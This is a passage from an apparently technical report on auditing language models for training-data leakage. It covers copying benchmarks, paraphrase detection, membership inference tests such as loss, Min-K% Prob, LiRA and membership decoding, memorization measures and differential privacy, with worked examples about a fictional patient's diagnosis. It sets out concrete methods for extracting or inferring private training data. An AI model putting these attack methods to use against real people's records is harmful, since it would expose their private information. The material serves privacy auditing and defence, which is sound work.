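On Llama 3 70B, MemFree also cut literal copying, from 10.5% to 0.6%, but barely changed event copying (6.9% to 7.2%) or character copying (15.6% to 15.5%). Further training that model to follow instructions reduced event copying to 1.2%. On Mixtral, the same training reduced literal copying from 1.0% to 0.1% but raised event copying from 1.3% to 2.0%.

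Judged against human annotations, the event checker found 87% of the events present, but only 68% of the events it flagged were real. On those figures it overcounts events by about 28%, so a story with five flagged events contains about four real ones on average. The threshold can also exclude stories that look copied. Chen and colleagues show a story by Llama 3 70B that resembles the first Harry Potter book. It has five of the book's characters but only three of its listed events, so it passes the character test but fails the event test. If the model had renamed the characters, the story would have failed the character test too.

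These rates come from 2023 and 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) covers more aspects of a text but tests only a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on around 500 translated excerpts from Dutch literature published before 1900. GPT-5-nano scored the outputs from 0 to 1 for similarity to the source in style and content, including narrative voice, characters and plot. In English, the average scores were between 0.18 and 0.30 before fine-tuning and at least 0.97 afterwards.

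That jump is weak evidence of non-literal copying, because the fine-tuned model was repeating the excerpts almost word for word, and a copy shares its source's style. The researchers next trained the model to stop reproducing some of the excerpts. Exact matches fell to zero, but average style and content scores fell only to between about 0.15 and 0.35, still above the original model's scores. Some of the remaining similarity may have come from the prompts, because the original model received general scenarios, whereas the later versions received the questions used in training, which mention characters and events from the source.

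### Three ways to compare meaning

For paraphrases, auditors have three main tools. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the auditor can score a pair on a single scale. An entailment model decides whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. A judging model is a general language model with instructions to rate or classify the pair. All three can go wrong on the same two sentences:

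- Source: "Helen Marsh has had type 1 diabetes since she was nineteen."
- Output: "Helen Marsh has had type 2 diabetes since she was nineteen."

An embedding model would probably score these as almost identical, although the output gives the wrong diagnosis. It might well give a lower score to a true paraphrase, such as one saying that Marsh has injected insulin since her teens because of an autoimmune disease. An entailment model should find that the sentences contradict each other. An auditor who takes that to mean nothing leaked will miss that the output correctly reveals that Marsh has diabetes and when it began. A judging model may report a close match if asked about overall similarity and no leak if asked whether the output gives the right diagnosis.

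The remedy is to split the source into separate facts and check whether the output reveals each one. These facts include that Marsh has diabetes, that it is type 1, and that it began at age nineteen. CopyBench similarly checks a story against a list of events.

A high embedding score may or may not be an error, depending on what information is secret. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model reveals the examples its developer used to improve its skills. OLMo 2 13B produced a multiple-choice maths problem that matched a training example except for small changes, including different numbers in four of the five answer options. The embedding score was 0.986, but the similarity based on edit distance was only 0.699, well below the usual cutoff of 0.9. A competitor could learn as much from the altered problem as from the original, so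 the embedding score is the better measure of leakage in this case. If the secret were a bank account number, a version with different digits would reveal almost nothing, so a high embedding score would be an error.

Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts this kind of extraction at least tenfold. The estimate depends on a similarity cutoff of 0.95, which they chose by reading examples, and high scores are easy to get. When they gave the model only the marker that begins any text, its outputs averaged 0.857 against their closest training examples. Adding the marker that opens a user's turn raised the average to 0.892. The search compared each output with about 939,000 examples and kept the best score, so it would probably find something similar even for an ordinary question. A proper baseline would apply the same search to outputs from a model that had never trained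 on those examples.

The auditor also has to discount information that the prompt supplied. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) does this to distinguish "idea memorization" from ordinary summarizing. It counts output as memorization only if the output contains information from the part of the source that the prompt left out, because a model could produce the rest by condensing the prompt.

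### Why a baseline for meaning is harder to build

A matched comparison needs control texts that the model was not trained on. An auditor can check for shared wording by searching the training data for near duplicates and discarding any control that has one. Checking for shared meaning would also require finding every review, summary and piece of fan fiction that conveys the same content in other words. A novel published after the training cutoff may have new wording but a plot that appears hundreds of times in the training data. Llama 3.2 1B's scores of 0.18 to 0.30 before fine-tuning give some idea of how much similarity a model can show without special exposure to a text.

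*Hubble* (2025) took pairs of paraphrases, put one of each pair in the training data and kept the other as a control. It then measured how often a model gave the trained version higher probability, with 50% expected by chance. Models began to favor the trained version after as few as four copies. Because both versions say the same thing, the comparison isolates memorized wording very well but cannot detect learned meaning. A model that retained the fact but not the wording might give both versions equally high probability, and the test would miss what it had learned.

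For near copies, a beam search can add up the probabilities of strings within five edits of the original. This doesn't work for measuring whether a model reveals the same meaning, because no one can list all the ways to state, for example, a diagnosis. The auditor has to sample outputs and classify them, so the classifier's errors affect the result. Running the same classifier on controls can correct for some of those errors if the controls are equally hard to classify.

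### Learning a fact without memorizing the sentence

Researchers can avoid having to find unseen content by inventing it. For *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 100 fictional events with invented people and places. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured fact sheet and 15 documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It also wrote 7,500 questions about the 1,500 documents. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the document, which left 3,036 questions.

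They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. They tested for memorized wording by trying to extract the last 50 tokens of each document, and for learned facts by asking multiple-choice questions that had not been in the training data.

Different conditions favoured the two kinds of learning. After enough passes through the same texts, the models could reproduce document endings word for word. When the researchers raised the share of invented text to 50% or 100%, the models memorized wording but showed no sign of more general learning. Performance on the questions improved much earlier, within five passes, and most when the models had read about each event in several documents. Training on the fact sheets helped least, even though the sheets stated the facts most plainly and the model had almost memorized them.

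The fact-sheet result has two possible causes. There was only one sheet per event, so the models trained on less varied text, and because the set was small, they also trained on each sheet many more times. The experiment does not separate these effects, but it shows that a model can nearly memorize a text and still answer questions about it poorly. An auditor therefore needs to test both memorization and question answering.

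As a control, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and then asked it about all the events.

| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The second row shows that only half a point of the gain is specific to the events the model read about. Chance could easily produce a difference that small with 1,984 questions in the first group and 1,052 in the second. Without the second row, an auditor would conclude from the gain that the model had learned many of the invented facts.

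One question about an omitted event shows how the model could improve without knowing the answer. The question was who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright", the only person on the list, afterward. The model had probably learned what answers in this invented world tend to look like. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong options were too easy to rule out, and they have since released a second set of questions to address this.

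The experiment shows that a fact test needs held-out facts of the same kind. To test whether a model has learned Marsh's diagnosis, an auditor should offer several plausible diseases as answers and ask the same question about comparable patients whose records the model has never seen. The experiment doesn't show that models fail to learn individual facts, since other measurements in the study found somewhat better predictions when training covered every event.

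### When learning a fact is a leak

Most facts a model learns are ones its developer wants it to learn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example that a model should be able to tell a user why cats see well in the dark, even if its training data explained this only in an encyclopedia article about cats' eyes. CopyBench counts the ability to answer questions about a novel as a benefit, scored from 0 to 100. Llama 3 70B, which copied more than the 8B version, also scored higher, at 40.0 compared with 18.6. The instruction training that cut the 70B model's literal copying to 0.2% also lowered this score to 30.2.

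The same test would count a correct answer about Marsh's diabetes as a success. The score doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from a breach of confidence, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which facts are secret and from whom. Hartmann and colleagues list personal information and cryptographic keys among the facts that do harm when memorized. As with the clinic letter, comparing the model with one trained without a record can show whether that record was the source.

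Hartmann and colleagues note that repeating public information about a person outside its original context can still harm their privacy. If Marsh had mentioned her diabetes in a patient group's online newsletter, a model that told her employer about the diabetes would be repeating a published fact. The leakage would be zero if measured against what a reader of the newsletter already knew, but her employer might never have seen the newsletter.

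## Testing whether a text was in the training data

A model can reveal that a text was in its training data without outputting a word of it. Researchers usually describe membership inference, the attempt to detect this, as a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee draws a text at random from the members, and on tails from the non-members.
2. The tester receives the text and can query the model, but does not see the coin.
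3. The tester computes a score for the text and answers "member" if the score reaches a threshold.

Random guessing is right half the time, so a test has to do better than that to show any leakage. Most scores require the probability the model assigns to each token. Observers who see only generated text can instead sample continuations of the document's opening and count the word sequences they share with the real continuation, an alternative mentioned in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026).

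### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts it on average:

loss = −(1/*n*) × [ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(token *n*)]

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, so a low loss suggests that a text was in the training data. But the loss may be low just because the text is easy to predict, like the confidentiality notice at the bottom of a clinic's letter.

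Min-K% Prob, a method from 2023, averages the log probabilities of the least probable K% of a text's tokens (often 20%). An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, and training on the text makes those words more probable.

The sentence "She has had type 1 diabetes since she was nineteen" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. A model that has never seen the clinic letter might give its lowest probabilities to "type" (0.01) and "nineteen" (0.02). Its Min-20% score would then be the average of ln 0.01 and ln 0.02, or −4.26. If training on the letter raised those probabilities to 0.05 and 0.2, and they were still the two lowest, the score would rise to −2.30. The average log probability over all ten words would rise by only 0.39 if the other eight stayed the same.

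Neither score shows how probable the text would have been without training on it. A tester can estimate this with a reference model that has not seen the text, by subtracting one model's loss from the other's. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, uses many reference models:

1. Train the reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of them will have trained on the letter.
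2. Compute the letter's loss under each reference model, keeping the losses from models that trained on it separate from the rest.
3. Fit a bell curve to each group of losses.
4. Compute the letter's loss under the target model. Divide the height of the "trained on it" curve at that loss by the height of the other curve.

Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models that trained on the letter and 2.2 for models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.05, the ratio is about 2.7, meaning this loss is that many times as likely if the letter was a member. If one letter in a hundred is a member, this loss only raises the probability of membership from 1% to 2.7%.

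### Why average accuracy misleads

Two tests might each be applied to 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first flags ten members and no non-members, so it classifies 50.5% of the texts correctly. The second flags 600 members and 400 non-members, so it classifies 60% correctly. The first test is less accurate, but it is the greater threat to the ten people whose records it flags, because it raises no false alarms. Of the texts the second test flags, 40% are non-members, even though half of all the texts are members.

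Researchers report the true-positive rate, the share of training texts a test correctly identifies, at a low false-positive rate such as 1%. They also report the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have an AUC well above 0.5 and still identify almost no training texts at a low false-positive rate.

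Members are usually much rarer in practice than in the game. If 100 of 10,000 texts are members, a test with a 5% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags five members and 99 non-members, so only 4.8% of the flagged texts are members. The flag is still evidence, because it makes membership nearly five times as probable. If a lawyer already believed, based on server logs, that the chance of membership was 50%, the same flag would raise it to 83%.

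### Evaluations that detected the date

Many early evaluations overstated how well these tests work, because the members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. The benchmark WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023, so a test could score well by detecting changes in vocabulary or subject. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations that split texts at a model's training cutoff often reported AUCs of around 0.8. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published tests on several such benchmarks.

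Before using the model, an auditor can train a classifier on the text alone to separate members from non-members. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the model. For clinic letters, the classifier might pick up the name of a drug that came into use after the training cutoff.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark that passes this check. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and their text-only classifier stayed within 0.02 of chance in every domain. To measure the effect of mismatch, they then replaced the matched members with random ones. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling. On one set of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of a closely related test by 0.31. A badly matched benchmark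 can therefore understate a test's performance as well as overstate it.

### How well the tests work on language models

Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a scale that earlier researchers had considered impractical. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a large web dataset. For models that saw each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, even with 128 reference models per test. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the reference models to 256 made almost no difference, so a shortage of them did not explain the low AUC. Repeating the training data had a larger effect, raising one model's AUC from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

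LiRA's verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. For many training texts, the chance that LiRA would identify them as members was close to 50%, and changing the order of the training data could flip the verdict.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested a model trained with a real developer's recipe. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for OLMo 2 1B and the order in which it was used. The team repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training but replaced about 0.2% of the data with other documents. To select these, they sorted documents into 7,814 pairs with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair. The institute's original model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, served as an almost ideal reference model.

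Training on a document once left a clear trace on average. Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner in 85% of cases. How much of this a tester could detect depended on the reference model:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.519 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.527 |
| Loss compared with an earlier version of the model | 0.603 |
| Loss compared with a model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
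| Loss compared with the original run | 0.767 |

Even the best comparison in the table identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.2% of the documents tested were members, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. Outsiders would not have the original run, and retraining a model requires the developer's exact data mixture, which most companies keep secret.

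These averages combine very different rates for different kinds of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the same comparison identified 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The true-positive rate again rose sharply with repetition. For arXiv papers, it was 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The rates at the higher exposure levels are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

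The study also shows why testers still need matched texts when they have a good reference model. ArXiv papers that the team never inserted became more probable too, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Their log probability per token rose by an average of 0.042, and inserting a particular paper added an extra 0.023 for that paper. A tester who compared one clinic's letters with news articles could likewise wrongly conclude that a model had seen those letters, when it had only seen letters from other clinics.

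In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues obtained somewhat better results without reference models trained for the purpose. They ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and two tests tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of the two is an old, simple test that compares a text's loss with its size after file compression. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.66, well above the 0.527 that Banaei and colleagues found. They point out that *OLMo-Detect* does not match texts on difficulty, which could explain part of the gap. The training texts used in *OLMo-Detect* also often appeared several times in the training data, and most of the models were larger than those Banaei and colleagues tested.

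The tests did unusually well on curated school maths problems. Five of them averaged an AUC of 0.97 on one such set with the 32-billion-parameter model, while results on ordinary web pages were much weaker. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test's published score will hold for medical letters.

### Turning a membership signal into text

A membership test normally starts with the whole text. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, apply one to each possible next token instead, so that an observer who has only the beginning of a text can try to recover the rest. Their method, membership decoding, takes the target model's 20 most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest score:

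score = 2 × P<sub>target</sub> / (1.5 × P<sub>reference</sub> + 0.5)

Suppose that after "She has had", the target model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.40 and "type" 0.35. Greedy decoding would choose "asthma". If a small reference model gives "asthma" 0.40 and "type" only 0.05, the scores are 0.73 for "asthma" and 1.22 for "type", so membership decoding chooses "type".

Chen and Shokri tested membership decoding on the last ten tokens of 7,000 training texts. Greedy decoding with Pythia 6.9B reproduced 10.5% of these endings. In another 8.2%, exactly one of the ten tokens was not the model's first choice, and membership decoding recovered about 9% of those. It recovered almost none of the endings with two such tokens. It also failed on about 13% of the endings that greedy decoding got right, so it recovers slightly fewer texts than greedy decoding, but using both would recover more than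 either alone.

The experiment shows that a membership signal can sometimes expose content that greedy decoding misses. It is weaker evidence that models partially memorize about 90% of training texts. That figure includes every ten-token ending with at least one wrong token, even if nearly all ten were wrong, and the study did not measure how many tokens the model would predict correctly in comparable unseen texts.

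### Comparing a model with and without the text

Banaei and colleagues measured the average effect of training on a document. Counterfactual memorization measures the effect for one particular text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined it as a difference between two averages:

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

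If models that trained on the clinic letter predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models that did not predict 40%, the score is 0.30. For a standard software licence, the figures might be 98% and 97%, for a score of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues estimated these averages by training 400 models on different subsets of a dataset. Satvaty and colleagues report that the highest scores went to unconventional texts, such as passages in capitals, tables, lists and multilingual pages.

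Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, argue that even this comparison can count too much. A model trained without a text first gets better at predicting it, by learning the language in general, and may later get worse as it overfits to its own training data. Their alternative, contextual memorization, uses the best loss that the model without the text ever reaches:

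counterfactual score = (current loss without *x* − loss with *x*) / current loss without *x*

contextual score = (lowest loss without *x* − loss with *x*) / lowest loss without *x*

Suppose one model is trained on the letter and another is trained without it. After five passes through the data, the first model's loss on the letter is 1.2. The second model's loss on it fell to 1.0 after three passes and has since risen to 1.5. The counterfactual score is 0.2. The contextual score is zero because the second model's lowest loss is below the first model's current loss. If the first model's loss later falls to 0.6, the contextual score becomes 0.4.

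The counterfactual and contextual measures can both contradict an extraction test. Ghosh and colleagues trained 18 models on artificial languages, where they could control how often each string appeared. They used a fixed loss threshold to represent extraction-style measures. In one experiment, the most frequent string was the first to count as memorized under this threshold but the last under the other two measures, because the models could already predict a frequent string well without training on it. More training data increased memorization according to the threshold and decreased it according to the other two measures.

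Ghosh and colleagues also rechecked 10,000 strings that an earlier study had classed as memorized by Pythia 1B. OLMo 1B, which has different training data, reproduced 39% of them at least as accurately as Pythia did. Many were lists of consecutive dates or numbered variables, which any capable model could continue. But some were common software licences, which OLMo had probably also seen, so its success doesn't prove that Pythia had not memorized them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the strings contain no sensitive personal information, but this is true only if published details don't count as sensitive, because one of their own examples includes a programmer's name and email address.

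Membership tests can detect training texts that users are unlikely ever to see in a model's output. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the membership test LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. A user would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to output even the most extractable of those 713.

### What membership reveals

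Revealing that a person's record was in the training data is itself a serious breach when everyone in the data shares a sensitive trait. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its diabetes register, which lists names, addresses and dates of birth. An employer who knows these details about an employee can write out what her entry would look like. If the employer can then determine that the entry was in the training data, they learn that she has diabetes, even though the entry doesn't mention the disease.

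How much the employer learns still depends on the strength of the test. If the employer starts with a 1% prior, a flag from the test in the base-rate example raises it to only 4.8%. If the register entry appeared eight times in the training data and was detected at the 79% rate for repeated arXiv papers, the posterior would be about 44%. A hospital should therefore remove duplicate records before training. Differential privacy can also limit how well any membership test performs.

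A publisher or clinic can more easily prove that a model was trained on its texts if it can test many of them together. With their best reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. With an earlier version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs. These figures assume that each suspected member has a comparable partner that the developer certainly did not use. Without such partners, adding more texts doesn't help, because training on similar material shifts the scores of the whole collection in the same direction. Even a sound positive result doesn't show that the model can output any of the texts it was trained on.

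Near-duplicates make it ambiguous whether a text was in the training data. If the developer collected only another website's copy of the clinic letter, with a changed date, the original is a non-member under an exact definition but a member under the near-verbatim one that Cooper and colleagues use. Benchmarks also differ in how much overlap with the training data they allow a non-member to have. Shi and colleagues reject a non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occur in the training data, while an earlier benchmark, MIMIR, set the limit at 80%. A letter that shares half of its sequences with a training document could therefore count as a non-member in MIMIR but not in Shi and colleagues' benchmark.

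A copy with a different date harms Marsh as much as the original, so a test on her behalf should count it. A lawyer who has to trace the letter to the clinic's own page needs evidence from outside the model. Duplicates also lower counterfactual memorization scores. If five websites carried the letter, each copy would score close to zero even if the model could reproduce the letter in full, because removing one copy would barely change the model's predictions.

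## Limiting what any one record can change: differential privacy

When an extraction or membership test fails, a better test might still succeed. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what any test, including future ones, can reveal about any one record. A developer obtains it by changing the training process so that adding or removing any one record has only a limited effect on which model comes out.

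### The definition

Training involves chance. Software picks the examples for each step at random, and private training also adds random noise, so the same data can produce different models. Let *D* be a dataset, *D*′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and *S* any set of possible models. A training process *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of *D*, *D*′ and *S*:

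P(*A*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*A*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. For example, *S* could be all the models that answer "type 1 diabetes" when someone asks what illness Helen Marsh has. Suppose training without the clinic letter has a 0.1% chance of producing such a model. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most 0.74%, because e<sup>2</sup> is about 7.39.

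The allowance δ has to be tiny. A process that publishes each record in full with probability δ and otherwise ignores the data satisfies the definition even when ε is zero. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would publish one record on average. Developers therefore try to keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

Since *S* can be any set of models, the guarantee covers exact copies, paraphrases and signs that a record was in the training data. It holds whatever the observer already knows, and even if the observer has the weights. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) contrasts this with near access-freeness, which limits only a model's outputs. However, differential privacy in training does not protect files that an assistant reads while working, such as Marsh's own copy of the letter.

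### Clipping and noise

The standard training method comes from Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each weight to predict the batch better. The private version changes this as follows:

1. Pick a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
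2. Clip each gradient. If its length is above a fixed bound *C*, shrink it to *C*.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise whose size is proportional to *C*.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Suppose *C* is 1 and a standard confidentiality notice has a gradient of length 0.8. The clinic letter contains an unusual name and date, so its gradient might have length 12. Clipping shortens the letter's gradient to length 1 and leaves the notice's unchanged. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the letter was in the batch.

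The amount of noise depends on the most that one example can contribute, regardless of batch size. A pattern shared by thousands of examples adds up and stands out from the noise, but a detail from a single example does not. Private training therefore works best with very large batches. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of a model trained this way, recommends using a much smaller model and a much larger batch than a developer would use without differential privacy.

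The running total is an upper limit on the privacy loss, so the true leakage can be well below the published ε. The limit also depends on the mathematics used to compute it. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Abadi and colleagues' accounting method made it possible to prove values of ε below 10, and later work tightened the analysis further.

### The limit on membership tests

A membership test for the clinic letter divides all possible models into those that lead it to answer "member" and those that do not. Let *S* be the models that lead it to answer "member". The test's true-positive rate is the probability that training with the letter produces a model in *S*, and its false-positive rate is the same probability for training without the letter. Substituting these into the definition gives the bound stated in *That which we call private* (2019):

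true-positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false-positive rate + δ

When ε is 2 and δ is negligible, a test can identify at most 0.74% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and at most 7.4% at a 1% rate. At the 1% rate, the best test that Banaei and colleagues ran on an ordinary model identified 3.8% of members, which is within the limit, but 52% of Stack Exchange posts, which is far above it.

The bound is not useful at high false-positive rates. At 20%, it allows a true-positive rate of 148%. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) combines it with a second limit, obtained by applying the definition to the models that the test does not flag. At ε = 2, the two limits together allow a test to identify 88% of members while wrongly flagging 12% of non-members. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that a test can reach this combined limit in some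 cases, so an ε of 2 is a weaker guarantee than the figures for low false-positive rates suggest.

The definition also limits how much an observer's belief can change. The odds that a record was a member can grow by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses this limit as a formula for the highest possible posterior. An employer who thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee is in a hospital's diabetes register starts with odds of 1 to 99. If the hospital trains with ε = 2, the odds can rise to 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 7%. With the same ε, an observer who starts at 50% can reach 88%.

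*Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) uses the same relationship to calculate ε from the highest belief a developer is willing to allow. To keep the employer's belief at or below 5%, the hospital would need an ε of about 1.65 or less.

When δ is above zero, *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that the limit on belief can fail if training produces a rare outcome whose probability is comparable to δ. The limit on true-positive rates does not fail in this way because it averages over all outcomes. Researchers are still working out the limits on belief for some versions of the definition. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) derives them for a version that replaces a record instead of adding or removing one.

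### What counts as one record

All these figures describe the protection for one record, and the developer decides what a record is. It could be a sentence, a fixed-length sequence of tokens, a document, or everything one person wrote. If a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the clinic letter fits inside one, whereas a 90,000-word novel fills more than a hundred. The same ε therefore gives the letter much better protection than the novel.

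Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. To compare training on ten copies of a letter with training on none, remove the copies one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, so ten removals can change it by e<sup>10ε</sup>. This property is called group privacy. If ε is 2 for one copy, the limits for several copies are:

| Copies | ε for all copies | Most members a test can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest belief from a 1% prior |
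|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The table leaves out δ, which also grows with the number of copies. A δ of one in ten billion for a single copy becomes about 0.8% for ten, so the definition guarantees almost nothing for a record that appears ten times.

A model can have a weak guarantee and still not leak. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13, the noise kept the model from learning any of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. If each of the 60 repetitions counts as a record, the group guarantee for that fact has an ε of 780, which is too weak to be meaningful.

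### What the definition permits

Differential privacy uses the posterior-to-posterior comparison that Kifer and colleagues favour. It therefore permits a model to reveal anything it would have learned without a person's record, even if that harms the person, as in Mr S's case. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) points out that such findings can also help. For example, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise because of a study on cancer may decide to quit.

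In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that an observer could not have learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful release can meet this goal if observers may have outside knowledge. Suppose a database reveals the average height of Lithuanian women, and an observer has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average. The observer can then work out her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

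The proof generalizes this example. A useful release must contain something its readers could not have predicted, and an insider can use that as the key to a code. Suppose a hospital is about to publish how many diabetes patients it has, and outsiders think the number is equally likely to be even or odd. An insider who knows both the number and Marsh's diagnosis writes either "She has diabetes if the number is even" or "She has diabetes if the number is odd", whichever gives the right answer. The note reveals nothing by itself, but once the hospital publishes the number, anyone with the note learns whether Marsh has diabetes. Adding noise to the published figures does not prevent this, because the insider can use a code that tolerates errors.

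Encryption avoids this because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not, but a legitimate user of a public database or model can also be the eavesdropper.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that the observer in their proof is "arguably contrived". Few people receive coded notes from insiders. But the same problem arises in ordinary life when Marsh's colleague sees her inject herself and asks a chatbot what it might mean. Preventing that disclosure would require stopping the model from explaining what insulin is for. Dwork responded to the problem by replacing the absolute goal with a relative one, that taking part should add little to a person's risk.

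### Secrets that several people share

That relative promise assumes that a person's secrets are in that person's record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is rarely true of ordinary text. In one of its examples, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and he later tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's two messages, which reveal her secret, and deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves his message to Charlie. A guarantee for Alice's data therefore does not cover what Bob wrote about her, however strong the guarantee is.

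Group privacy protects a secret less as more people share it, even though the secret does not become less sensitive. About 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, for a year before publication. If a developer had trained a model on their emails with ε = 2 for each journalist, the combined ε would have been about 600. Removing duplicates would not have helped much, because the journalists discussed the same material in different words. Brown and colleagues say that ideally the guarantee would apply to each secret and cover every text that mentions it. But the developer would then have to identify the secrets and find every mention, and one of the main attractions of differential privacy is that it avoids this task.

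A defender can answer that the guarantee still holds and was never meant to protect Alice from Bob. Brown and colleagues accept the mathematics, and agree that training with differential privacy is better for an individual than training without it and that actual leakage is often lower than the proven limit. But they object to calling the result privacy-preserving. They would prefer developers to train only on text intended for the public, and to use a person's private data only to personalize a model for that person.

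Protecting larger units partly answers the objection. Treating everything a clinic wrote about a patient as one unit would cover repeated letters, but not a cousin's blog post. The objection is weak for a search history or a password, which usually stays in one person's data, but largely right for a diagnosis that relatives, doctors and insurers all mention. An auditor should therefore check how many protected units contain the secret before relying on the published ε.

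Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that methods for protecting what users type into chatbots often overlook how what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. More than three-quarters of the 31 research papers they reviewed proposed a method for all uses. None of the 11 publicly available tools they examined used differential privacy.

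### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of such a model a year later. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

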